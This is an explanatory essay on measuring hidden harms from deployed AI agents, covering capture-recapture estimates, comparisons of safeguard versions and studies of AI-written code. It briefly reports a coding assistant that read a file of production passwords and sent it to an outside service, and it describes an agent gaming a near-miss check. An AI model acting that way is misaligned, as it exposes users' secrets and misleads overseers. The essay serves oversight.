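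The analyst also has to choose which pair terms to include. *Under-reporting of pertussis in Ontario* compared models using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra terms. A later study, *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, included every pair because all its sources turned out to be dependent. Extra terms make the result less precise. With all three pairs, the 95% interval for the company's 45 unseen harms would run from roughly 8 to 250. Leaving out all three would make the interval much narrower, but the estimated total would be 116, which is too low.

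If only two lists are dependent, it is simpler to merge them. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* merged two closely linked sets of official death records and compared the result with church records. Merging the company's log review and complaints gives a list of 55 harms, 22 of them also in the scan, so the estimate is 55 × 52/22 = 130. Chapman's version gives 128, with an interval from 107 to 169. This works because the scan in the example is independent of both other searches. A real company would have to justify that assumption from how it carried out the searches.

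### A lower bound

Anne Chao, a statistician, published a method in 1987 that sets a minimum instead of estimating the total. It uses f₁, the number of harms that exactly one searcher found, and f₂, the number that exactly two found. With t searchers,

unseen harms ≥ ((t − 1)/t) × f₁²/(2f₂).

The bound holds for any mixture of harms that are easy and hard to find, as long as the searchers are equally good and work independently. For example, three reviewers read the same logs, which contain traces of 40 easy harms and 60 hard ones. Each reviewer finds half of the easy harms and a tenth of the hard ones. On average, about 30 harms will be on one reviewer's list, 17 on two and 5 on all three. The formula adds 18 unseen harms to the 52 known ones, for a minimum of 70. This bound is correct, but it is 30 below the true total of 100.

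Chance can still push the calculated bound above the true total, especially when f₂ is small. If only 3 harms had been on exactly two lists, the formula would have added 100. The bound can also be too high when one search finds a larger share of the harms than another. For the company's log review and complaints, the formula gives 82 harms, but only 80 exist if those searches are independent.

### How the method performed in software inspections

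Software engineers first adapted the method to count defects. In 1972 Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones they had missed. Musa and colleagues later objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. If testers find 16 of 20 planted defects and 40 real ones, the method estimates 50 real defects in total, but if those 40 are only half of the real defects, the true total is 80. Later researchers compared the defect lists of people who had inspected the same document separately.

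The most thorough test is by Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They used data from an experiment in which software professionals at NASA read requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers combined individual inspectors' lists into every possible team of two to six and compared each team's estimate with the known number of defects. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met their standard of a median error within 20% and no extreme estimates. One estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true number.

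They recommended the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it adds (t − 1)/t × f₁ to the known total. For the three log reviewers, this gives 52 + 20 = 72 harms. Because the estimator doesn't divide by the overlap, a small overlap can't make the estimate extremely large. It performed acceptably with four or more inspectors, but with three inspectors its median estimate was 27% too low.

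The hardest case is having only two lists, as many companies would. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) used part of the same data and reported that Lincoln-Petersen gave no estimate for 29% of two-person teams and never exceeded the true number of defects for the rest. These results are connected because the method gives no estimate when two inspectors find no defects in common, and those teams would have had the highest estimates. For two inspectors, El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's version, which worked best in their simulations.

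These tests favour the method in some ways. The inspectors worked separately on identical documents, and the researchers resolved doubtful matches by hand. For the NASA documents, the "known" defects were the ones people found later in development, so the benchmark omits any that nobody ever found. Briand and colleagues also mention a study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. A company could easily ask its log reviewers the same question.

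Other evidence is less consistent. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also concluded, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that software work doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions and that the estimates are too low. But *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008), which used a student project's requirements documents containing naturally occurring defects, found estimates that were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, that most evaluations recommended the jackknife estimator, but that practical experience with it was lacking.

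### Rediscovered vulnerabilities

Software vulnerability records provide evidence of how often separate searches find the same problem outside experiments. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 records of mostly serious vulnerabilities in four software projects. At least two separate parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The share ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android.

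The data undercount duplicates because people have little reason to report a vulnerability once a patch is public. We therefore can't use capture-recapture to infer from such low overlap that most vulnerabilities are still undiscovered. Herr and colleagues could usually count only duplicates reported before the patch, which someone at OpenSSL told them could take as little as seven days. Some duplicates were also missing from the records. Two groups found the Heartbleed vulnerability within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one.

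Mistakes can also increase the apparent overlap. The first version of the study counted some duplicates that Google's testing software had generated or that one person had submitted twice. After the researchers removed these and added newly available records, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points. A company could make the same mistake by counting two alerts from one monitor as separate discoveries.

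The same data suggest that some vulnerabilities are easier to find than others. In Chrome, 10.8% of vulnerabilities had at least one duplicate report, but about 20% of those had more than one. Differences in how long vulnerabilities stayed unpatched could also contribute to this gap. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the chance of rediscovery as a measure of how hard a vulnerability is to find.

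### Harms that no search can find

All these estimates cover only harms that at least one of the searches could have found. The searches in the original example missed the 25 unseen harms by chance, so a second log review of the same quality would find about half of them. The invented company's 20 undiscoverable harms leave no usable trace, so more searches would bring the known total closer to 80 but never to 100.

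*Capture Recapture* (Fewster, 2015) explains that ecologists estimate how many animals they never caught from how often they missed the animals they caught at least once. An animal that never goes near a trap does not affect that estimate. Similarly, if an agent overpays a refund and nobody recorded what the customer was entitled to, neither a complaint nor a log review is likely to reveal the error. A company with 20 such harms and one with 2,000 would have the same lists and the same estimate of 80.

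In practice, harms that are almost impossible to find look the same as harms that are impossible to find. If each search had a 1% chance of finding a particular harm, both searches would miss it about 98% of the time. Separating the two groups takes a new kind of search that can find harms the others can't, such as asking customers to confirm payments they would not have questioned.

### Whether the method is worth using

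Some of these problems might be reason enough for a company not to use capture-recapture on its lists. Ecologists decide where and when to set their traps, whereas complaints and log reviews come from people who talk to each other and follow up each other's leads. Two lists give three counts, and the model uses all three to estimate the total and the success rate of each search, so it fits perfectly even when the searches are dependent. Briand, El Emam and Freimut doubt that anyone would trust a method that is usually accurate but occasionally gives an extreme answer.

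But a company that reports only its 55 known harms is also assuming that there are no unseen ones. This implies an odds ratio of 0, meaning that the log review found every harm that customers didn't complain about, which is less plausible than independence. The company can instead show how the total depends on the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Unseen harms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 68 |
| 1 | 25 | 80 |
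| 2 | 50 | 105 |
| 3 | 75 | 130 |
| 5 | 125 | 180 |

Each of these figures is also uncertain because of chance variation. At an odds ratio of 3, the 95% interval is about 86 to 217. If complaints often prompt log checks and obvious harms reach both lists, the odds ratio is probably above 1, and the estimate of 80 is more likely to be too low than too high. The company can conclude this only if it has ruled out errors that push the estimate up, such as missed matches, early repairs and searches that cover different systems.

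The table can also help the company decide whether to withdraw the agent. If the company would do so at 100 traceable harms per 100,000 actions, the estimate reaches that threshold only if the odds ratio is at least 1.8. The people who handle complaints may know whether a ratio that high is likely, for instance because they pass most complaints to the log reviewers.

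## Comparing safeguard versions observed for different lengths of time

A company that finds too much harm may tighten its safeguards instead of withdrawing the agent, and will then want to know whether the change worked. Suppose the invented company used version 1 of its safeguards for twelve months and replaced it with version 2 two months ago. Both versions let through harm at the same rate, and people eventually discover 80 harms per 100,000 actions under each. Version 1's actions are now between 2 and 14 months old, while version 2's are all less than 2 months old.

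If the agent acts at a steady rate, the share of discoverable harms already known is the average of F over those ages. With a mean delay of three months, the average between ages u and v is

1 − 3 × (e^(−u/3) − e^(−v/3)) / (v − u).

This gives 0.87 for version 1 and 0.27 for version 2. Multiplying by 80 gives about 70 and 22 known harms per 100,000 actions, so version 2 looks 69% safer although nothing has improved. The error fades slowly, and version 2 will still look 24% safer once it has also run for a year. A company that compared every new version with the last one in this way would seem to make progress each time.

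Drug trials have a similar problem when patients are followed for different lengths of time. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) summarises an analysis of 186 side effects in 17 randomised trials. Dividing the number of patients with a recorded side effect by the total number of patients understated the risk by up to a factor of three, compared with the Aalen-Johansen estimate. When the researchers compared two treatments, these errors largely cancelled on average, but the ratio of the two risks was still up to three times too high in individual cases. Randomisation presumably helped the errors cancel by giving both groups similar follow-up, an advantage that safeguard versions run one after the other don't have.

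### Comparing actions of the same age

A common correction, dividing the number of events by the total follow-up time, makes the comparison worse here. Rufibach and colleagues note that many guidelines suggest it. Version 1's actions are 8 months old on average and version 2's are 1 month old, so the company would get about 9 known harms per 100,000 action-months for version 1 and about 22 for version 2. Version 2 would look two and a half times as harmful. The calculation assumes that harms are discovered at a constant rate after an action, but the rate is highest just afterward. In the drug trials, this assumption caused little error as long as the analysts accounted for competing events.

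Observing each action for the same length of time avoids this problem. When each action is observed for one month, both versions have 23 discovered harms per 100,000 actions. But half of version 2's actions are less than a month old and must be left out, so its rate is based on only 23 harms. Accounting for chance alone, version 2 could be anywhere from about 35% safer than version 1 to 53% worse (95% range). The comparison also assumes that harms of the same age are equally easy to discover under both versions.

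Kaplan-Meier curves rely on the same assumption but also use the younger actions, so the one-month figure for version 2 is based on about 35 harms instead of 23. The company should compare the versions only up to an age that enough of version 2's actions have reached. Version 1's curve continues to 14 months, but there is nothing to compare the rest of it with.

A discrete-time hazard model divides each action's life into months and estimates the chance of discovery in each month:

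log hazard = (effect of age) + b × (1 for version 2, 0 for version 1).

The ratio of the two versions' hazards is e^b. The model can also adjust for the kind of action or the size of a payment, which helps if version 2 handles a different mix of work. But it assumes that the ratio is the same at every age, which is correct if the versions differ only in how much harm they let through.

The company could also compare restricted mean survival times. According to *Quantifying treatment differences in confirmatory trials under non-proportional hazards* (2019), this measure is the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve up to a chosen time, or the average time without an event up to then. It doesn't require a constant hazard ratio, but *Beyond Fixed Restriction Time* (2025) warns that the difference between groups depends heavily on the time chosen. A more basic objection for agents is that discovering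 a harm later benefits nobody, whereas a patient benefits from dying later. If two versions cause identical harm, the one whose harm takes longer to discover gets the better score.

*Limited Follow Up Overlap in Causal Survival Analysis* (Tenkorang, Duah and Nyarko, 2026) shows that restricted means can be unreliable even when treatment is randomised and every patient has some chance of being observed to the end. If some kinds of patient are very unlikely to be observed that long, a few of them can dominate the result. The proposed remedy gives such patients less weight, which also changes the population that the result describes. For example, if version 2 began handling refunds only last week, a weighted comparison would mostly describe other actions. The remedy can't help where there is no follow-up at all, so it can't yet be used to compare the versions at twelve months.

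### Running both versions at once

The company could instead have kept version 1 running and assigned each customer to one of the versions at random. The actions would then have the same ages and dates under both versions, and even the raw counts would be comparable. Assigning customers is safer than assigning individual actions, because a customer who finds one wrong payment may check the others.

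Random assignment splits the data between the two versions, so after two months each would have 100,000 actions and about 22 known harms. The 95% range for their relative safety would run from 45% safer to 81% worse. Random assignment also leaves half the customers with the more harmful version while both are running. But the company can retire one version after three months and keep following the actions from those months for years to find the late harms.

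A staggered rollout moves departments to version 2 one after another, preferably in random order. Until the last department switches, the company can compare actions that departments on different versions took in the same month. This assumes that nothing else that affects discovery, such as how carefully managers check the agent's work, changes when a department switches. With only a few departments, one unusual department can decide the result.

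The safeguards also have to stay the same during the comparison. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities named this as an open problem in long experiments. If the company patches version 2 every week, its twelve-month result covers a series of versions, and the latest one may behave differently from the earlier ones.

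### When the new version changes detection

Suppose version 2 came with better logging, which doubles the hazard of discovery for its actions from 1/3 to 2/3 per month. The versions still cause the same harm. In a window of w months, the ratio of version 2's known harms to version 1's is

(1 − e^(−2w/3)) / (1 − e^(−w/3)) = 1 + e^(−w/3).

Version 2 therefore looks 72% worse with a one-month window, 51% worse with two months, and 14% worse with six, even though the true difference is always zero. The table shows how much safer or less safe it would look under each method.

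| Comparison | Same logging | Better logging in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All known harms per action | 69% safer | 49% safer |
| Known harms per month of follow-up | 147% worse | 310% worse |
| One-month window | No difference | 72% worse |
| Curves at two months | No difference | 51% worse |
| Restricted mean time lost within two months | No difference | 66% worse |
| Random assignment for two months, raw counts | No difference | 66% worse |

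Random assignment also fails, because the new logging comes with the new version, but it works if the company first installs that logging for both versions.

Waiting longer removes the error only if better logging speeds up discovery without uncovering more harms. If it also reveals 10 of the 20 harms that nobody would otherwise find, version 2 will end up with 90 known harms instead of 80 and look one eighth worse no matter how long the company waits.

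The hazard ratio falls from 1.72 in the first month after an action to 1.23 in the second. This is a sign that the apparent difference in harm may not be real, because a real difference would keep the ratio constant. With so few harms, chance could easily hide such a fall. A shift towards more obvious harms would also produce a similar fall.

Counting only customers' complaints doesn't solve the problem either, because harms that log reviews find first aren't counted as complaints. In the earlier example where either channel could find any harm, faster log reviews would reduce the number of complaints received within two months from about 10 to 7 per 100,000 actions, and version 2 would look safer.

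A more direct check is to take a sample of version 2's logs, remove the new details, and see which harms reviewers still find. The reviewers shouldn't know which version they are judging. Lin and Bonten warn in *The Dilemma of Assessment Bias in Infection Control Research* that results can be biased when the people deciding whether a patient had an infection know which treatment the patient received. Deciding whether an agent exceeded its permissions can require just as much judgement.

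### Closer surveillance in medicine

Hospitals that look harder for blood clots record more of them. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) analysed 954,926 discharges after major surgery at 2,786 American hospitals. Per 1,000 patients, the quarter of hospitals that used the least imaging did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the quarter that used the most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often but also recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients at the top of the quality scale, against 4.8 at the bottom). Some hospitals may scan more because their patients have more clots, although the researchers adjusted the clot rates for patients' risk.

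Differences in screening can hide the effect of a treatment. In Mohan, Guru and colleagues (2026), *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, the share of treated patients with a recorded clot ranged from 5.5% to 20.7%, depending on how intensively doctors screened for clots. The highest figure comes from a single group scanned twice a week, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

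The closest match to the two versions is *Preoperative prevalence and risk factors for thromboembolic events following tibial plateau fractures*. Doctors scanned one group of patients only if they had symptoms and a later group under a routine protocol. The researchers conclude that any comparison between the groups compares diagnostic strategies, not risks. They also can't separate the effect of screening from other changes over time. Even in the second group, doctors screened only 205 of 308 fractures, probably the more severe ones. A company that introduced better logging for its riskiest actions first would overstate version 2's harm rate in a similar way.

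An outcome that doesn't depend on screening can help. South Korea's recorded incidence of thyroid cancer in 2012 was 12 times that of 1999, according to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*. Deaths didn't rise similarly, which many researchers took as evidence that doctors were finding small cancers that would never have caused trouble. This reading is not fully settled, because *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* found that deaths among patients rose after 2013, when diagnoses were falling. Druszcz, Łapińska and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, consider overdiagnosis the main cause of the worldwide increase but note that large and advanced tumours have also become more common.

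For agents, the equivalent of deaths would be harms that people notice quickly under any version, such as the loss of a live database. If version 2 has more known harms but no more lost databases, better detection is a plausible explanation. This evidence is weak because such losses are rare and a safeguard may affect obvious and hidden harms differently.

Reports can also vary with how long a product has been in use. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* describes intensified surveillance during a drug's first six months, when company representatives visit doctors every two to four weeks. A company that watches each new version closely for its first few weeks makes detection depend on time since launch in the same way. Drug safety research has no standard correction for this. In *Diverging Safety Signals*, a study of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, reports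 about one drug peaked at the end of its second year on the market and then declined, while reports about the other two didn't follow that pattern.

### Age, action date and calendar date

A change in detection can distort the comparison even if it applies to both versions on the same day. Suppose the company searches all its logs one month after launching version 2 and finds half the discoverable harms that are still hidden. At that point, version 2's actions are less than a month old, while version 1's are between 1 and 13 months old. If the company counts only harms found within a month of the action, version 1's count stays at 23, because all its actions are already past that age. The count for the actions version 2 has let through so far rises to 51. Version 2 then looks more than twice as harmful, although the company searched both versions' logs in the same way.

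A model could give the month of the search its own effect. It is tempting to go further and let the hazard vary freely with age, action date and calendar date:

log hazard = A(age) + B(action date) + C(calendar date).

But calendar date is always action date plus age. If an analyst adds s × age to A and s × action date to B, and subtracts s × calendar date from C, the changes cancel and the model fits exactly as well as before. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) uses this algebra to show that the slopes of the three effects can't be separated.

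If the company's records show the same discovery pattern for every month's actions, the simplest explanation is that neither the harm rate nor the search has changed. But the records could look identical if the agent became about 10% safer each month while searches became about 10% more effective, provided older harms were also harder to find than they seem. The company therefore can't tell from these records alone whether its safeguards are working well or have achieved nothing.

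The data can still reveal sudden changes. *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models* (2021) explains that bends in the three effects can be identified even though straight-line trends cannot. The log search produces a jump on one calendar date, when each month's actions are at a different age, so a model can separate the jump from the effect of age. A sudden drop in harm at the launch of version 2 would also be visible against gradual trends. However, if better logging arrived with version 2, harm and detection changed for the same actions, and no analysis of dates can separate the two changes.

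Analysts usually fix one of the trends by assumption. *Replicating and extending chain-ladder via an age-period-cohort structure on the claim development* (2023) does this for insurance claims, following a convention from mortality research. *A stratified age-period-cohort model for spatial heterogeneity in all-cause mortality* (2018) states that the problem has no genuine solution, only constraints based on expert knowledge or mathematical convenience. A company can get some of that knowledge by recording reviewers' hours and the date of every change to its monitoring. It can then use those records instead of estimating a free calendar effect, if it assumes that they capture how well people were searching.

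### Waiting for the harm or relying on early signs

How long the company should wait depends on the size of the change it needs to detect. If version 2 had doubled the harm, its first month of actions would show about 45 harms within a month instead of 23, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The company could stop using version 2 while it checked whether better logging explained the rise. If version 2 had cut harm by a quarter, the expected difference would not reach two standard errors until the company had about four and a half months of data, and it might be preparing version 3 by then.

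The company could decide sooner by using near misses, which are harmful actions that a safeguard stopped. Near misses are more numerous than executed harms, and the company knows about them immediately. But they can make the worse safeguard version look better, as these invented figures per 100,000 executed actions show.

| | Harmful attempts | Near misses | Harmful executed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
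| Version 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Version 2 has a better check | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Version 2 makes the agent attempt less harm | 500 | 450 | 50 |

Harm halves in both cases, but near misses rise in one and fall in the other. Statisticians who use a surrogate index to predict late outcomes from early ones have to rule this out. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the usual assumptions. The comparison between the groups must be fair, the early measures must capture all the information the treatment gives about the late outcome, and the relationship between those measures and that outcome must be the same in the old and new data. A better check violates the last two assumptions, since 900 near misses used to go with 100 harms and 950 now go with 50.

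The early and late outcomes may also share a cause. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a shared cause can lead analysts to overestimate long-term effects, or even to expect a benefit where there is a loss. A department that gives its agent difficult work will probably have more near misses and more executed harms, but a safeguard that reduces the near misses may not reduce the harms.

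Online platforms have more experience with such predictions, and much of it is encouraging. Sigerson and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The paper concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, running more short tests is worth the loss of reliability. Most workshop participants thought effects rarely change direction.

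The exceptions matter for safeguards, though. Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Two months is also short compared with the longest delays in agent incidents.

The same experts found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, an early measurement of the long-term outcome. For agents, that would be the harms discovered in the first month. But they said this works poorly for infrequent, one-off events, and most harm from agents is of this kind. One participant warned that a proxy can stop working once people try to improve their score on it. For example, a team judged on near misses could make its agent avoid whatever triggers the check without making it less harmful.

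To validate a proxy, a company has to wait for the late outcome at least a few times. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared predictions with revenue after 18 months. After the first month, estimates from a combination of early measures were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. But choosing customers directly by their early revenue gave no detectable improvement over existing practice.

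To test near misses as a proxy for harm, the company would need several past changes of version, preferably with random assignment, and would have to follow the actions from each version until most discoverable harms had surfaced. It should record its prediction from near misses before it knows the result, then check whether it predicted both the direction and the size of the change correctly. Sigerson and colleagues add that a proxy usually works only for the kind of change it was tested on. Companies also tend to stop bad experiments early, so they have little evidence on whether a proxy would detect a harmful change. A company that releases a version every three months gains at most four test cases a year.

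The late harms also have to be found by a search that doesn't depend on the proxy. If one monitor both counts near misses and discovers executed harms, improving that monitor raises both numbers. Across several versions, near misses would then seem to predict harm very well, even if the actual amount of harm never changed.

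## Harms that build up slowly and have no moment of discovery

Every method described so far needs a date on which someone recognised a harm. That date means little when the harm consists of many small effects. An agent may enter slightly wrong figures in customer records, overpay suppliers by a few dollars at a time, or gain an access permission each month and never give any back. A reviewer who looked at only one of these actions might reasonably record no harm.

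TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer found with one of its own products. An engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some software changes, and the project's instructions directed it to an access token in a configuration file that also contained production passwords. The assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service in 10 sessions over three weeks. If someone noticed at the end of that time, the discovery delay would be three weeks counting from the first session and close to zero counting from the last. The total harm is also unclear. It is harder to model than overpayments, which add up dollar by dollar, because the tenth exposure of a password probably adds less harm than the first.

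### The threshold model

Suppose an invented company's agent overpays suppliers by $200 a week, and auditors investigate only when the accounts are out by $10,000. They will start looking after 50 weeks. In general, if harm accumulates at an average rate μ and people notice it at level c, then

mean delay = c/μ,

counting from the first error. The date of discovery therefore depends on where the auditors set the threshold as much as on what the agent did.

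If a new safeguard halves the weekly error from $200 to $100, the yearly loss falls from $10,400 to $5,200. The loss still reaches $10,000 before the company discovers it, but this now takes 100 weeks instead of 50. A company that judged the safeguard by the size of the losses it discovers would see no improvement, and if it looked at discovery delays, it would think the problem had become harder to find. Without the safeguard, lowering the discovery threshold to $5,000 would halve both the delay and the loss at discovery.

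Real errors vary from week to week. A common model for this is the Wiener process, in which the total rises at a steady average rate with normally distributed variation around it. Let σ be the standard deviation of one week's change. The time until the total first reaches c then follows an inverse Gaussian distribution with mean c/μ and shape c²/σ², which *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025) uses for patients whose health declines to a critical level. Its density is

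f(t) = c/(σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(c − μt)²/(2σ²t)).

*Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (2007) cites work from the 1970s that applied this distribution to hospital stays and staff turnover.

If σ is $500 in the example, half of all delays are shorter than about 47 weeks, and 80% fall between 30 and 74 weeks. Almost no discoveries happen at first, unlike in the earlier examples with exponential delays, where discoveries are most frequent right after the action. The chance of discovery within 13 weeks is about one in 30,000, although the agent has overpaid $2,600 on average by then. A company with a three-month observation window would almost certainly record no harm.

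The model assumes that the average rate stays constant, that each week's change is independent of the last, and that someone notices as soon as the total reaches c. A wrong price list would break the second assumption by causing the same error every week until someone replaced it. The total in a Wiener process can also fall, and with these numbers it would fall in about a third of weeks. That makes sense if underpayments partly offset overpayments. If the agent only overpays, a gamma process is more suitable because it never falls. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025) lists both processes among the most common models of gradual wear.

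Offsetting errors can hide harm completely. If overpayments and underpayments cancel out on average, μ is zero and the mean delay is infinite, yet some suppliers are still losing money. To detect this, the company would need to add up the errors for each supplier separately, or add up their sizes regardless of sign.

The threshold may also vary. *On competing risk and degradation processes* treats it as random, so the delays follow a mixture of inverse Gaussians. If half the company's departments investigate at $5,000 and half at $15,000, the mean delay is still 50 weeks, but it is 25 weeks in the first group and 75 in the second. An analyst who saw only the dates might conclude that the agent behaves worse in the departments that check more carefully.

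### Inspections and interval censoring

Auditors usually check the accounts at intervals. If they check every 13 weeks and the agent overpays $200 a week, the total is $7,800 at week 39 and $10,400 at week 52. The auditors learn only that the total passed $10,000 between those two checks, which statisticians call interval censoring.

Recording the delay as 52 weeks would overstate it by up to 13 weeks. An analyst can instead use the chance that the total crossed the threshold between the two checks,

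F(52) − F(39),

as that case's term in the likelihood, where F(t) is the chance of crossing by week t. With σ at $500, this is 0.61 − 0.29, or 0.32.

Rare inspections can make a small change in the agent look like a large one. With one audit a year, the auditors would discover the $200-a-week error at week 52. If a safeguard cut the error to $190 a week, the total at week 52 would be $9,880, just below the threshold, and the auditors wouldn't discover it until week 104, when the loss had reached $19,760. The weekly error would be 5% smaller, but the recorded delay would be twice as long and the loss nearly twice as large.

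Some studies of AI-written code check only once whether each flaw is still there. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) that AI tools had made in 6,299 public software projects. They used static analysis, software that scans code for suspicious patterns, to find the issues each commit introduced. They then checked whether each issue was still in the project's latest version. If an issue was gone, they knew only that someone had removed it between the commit and that version.

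Overall, 22.7% of the issues remained. The table gives the results by age, with the last column calculated from the study's counts.

| Age of the commit | Commits | Issues still present | Remaining issues per 100 commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 9 months | 17,612 | 22.8% | 28 |
| 6 to 9 months | 56,955 | 19.4% | 30 |
| 3 to 6 months | 79,986 | 28.2% | 39 |
| Under 3 months | 147,979 | 21.3% | 35 |

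The share of issues still present is higher at 3 to 6 months than under 3 months. It would fall with age if the age groups were alike, so the groups must differ, and the table can't show how quickly developers removed the issues from any one group. Liu and colleagues dated a few cases individually. A developer removed an unused variable the next day, but an undefined variable that could crash the program lasted 42 days. A network request without a time limit, which an agent added in December 2024, was still there when they checked. In a manual check of 99 issues, about 86% were real problems, and about 85% of the labels for whether an issue had survived were correct.

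### Total harm instead of a first event

The Kaplan-Meier method treats an account as harmed from its first known error and ignores every later one. For small repeated errors, the mean cumulative function is more useful because it tracks the average total harm per account, or per action, by a given age:

M(t) = sum of (harm at age tᵢ)/(accounts followed at age tᵢ), over all ages tᵢ up to t.

This invented example has four supplier accounts that the agent has handled for different lengths of time.

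| Age in months | Accounts still followed | Overpayments | Average total per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $40 to supplier A | $10 |
| 2 | 4 | $20 to supplier A | $15 |
| 3 | 3 | $30 to supplier B | $25 |
| 5 | 2 | $40 to supplier A | $45 |

Dividing the $130 by four accounts gives $32.50, which is too low because two accounts are less than five months old. Kaplan-Meier uses only the first overpayment to each supplier and estimates a 62.5% chance of at least one overpayment within five months. That figure would be the same if supplier A's later overpayments had been $20,000 instead of $20 and $40.

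The company needs to record each overpayment at the account's age when the overpayment happened. If it uses the audit date instead, the curve will jump at every audit. Data for the most recent months will be incomplete, so the curve should stop at the last full check. The method also assumes that accounts drop out of the data for reasons unrelated to the harm. If suppliers that the agent underpays tend to stop doing business with the company, the average underpayment will look too small.

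Averages are also more useful than running totals when use is growing. Liu and colleagues report that the number of AI-introduced issues still present rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. But nearly half the commits were less than three months old, and the number of remaining issues per 100 commits ranged only from 28 to 39. Most of the increase therefore came from the growing number of commits. These figures exclude issues that developers have since removed, whereas a mean cumulative function would still count the harm a flaw did before it was removed.

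### Long-term studies of AI-written code

Software projects keep a dated history of every change, so researchers can follow code long after an agent wrote it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed about 649,000 lines in 215 open-source projects for at least five months and compared agents' lines with human lines from the same projects. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) made a similar comparison in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 and classified the reason for each change.

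*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for fixes made within 30 days of an accepted change, using human reviewers and a language model to confirm that each fix corrected that change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) took monthly measurements of 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor and 1,380 similar projects that did not.

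| Study | What the researchers measured | AI-written code or projects using Cursor, compared with the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Any change to a line | 17% lower rate |
| Xia and Miller | Any change to a line | 11% higher rate, not statistically significant |
| Xia and Miller | Changes that correct a fault | 49% higher rate |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% of accepted changes, against 2.3% |
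| He and colleagues | Static-analysis warnings | 30% more |
| He and colleagues | Complexity, a score for how hard code is to understand | 42% more |

The first result favours the agents if developers leave good code alone, but developers also change good code to add features and may leave bad code alone because nobody uses it. The result also depends on weighting every accepted change equally. When every line is weighted equally instead, a few very large changes dominate and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

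In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) later ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same code. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub's Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the effect but almost never its direction. For Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks by itself, the result depended on the method. When the analysis treated every line as independent, Devin's lines seemed to change sooner than human ones in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. That number fell to 3, no more than chance would produce, when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

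The measured lifespan of a line of code depends on what counts as its death. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, studied 32.5 million lines in 120 projects without separating agents' code from people's. Half of the lines lasted at least 3.0 years if he followed them through moves and rewrites, but only 1.3 years if he counted each move or rewrite as a death. About a quarter of lines disappeared with their whole file or in a large deletion, which is weak evidence of whether any particular line was good.

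Corrections are closer to a measure of harm. In Xia and Miller's data, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines by 180 days. But when Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result for corrections depended on how they classified the reasons for changes. More fixes could also mean that developers check agents' code more closely. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a 30-day window, which misses any fault fixed later.

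Other results are more favourable to AI. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that corrections made up a smaller share of later changes in AI-generated files than in human-written ones. In Liu and colleagues' data, AI commits removed slightly more code smells (signs that code will be hard to maintain) than they introduced, about 440,000 compared with 433,000. But they introduced roughly 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their figures can't show whether people would have done better.

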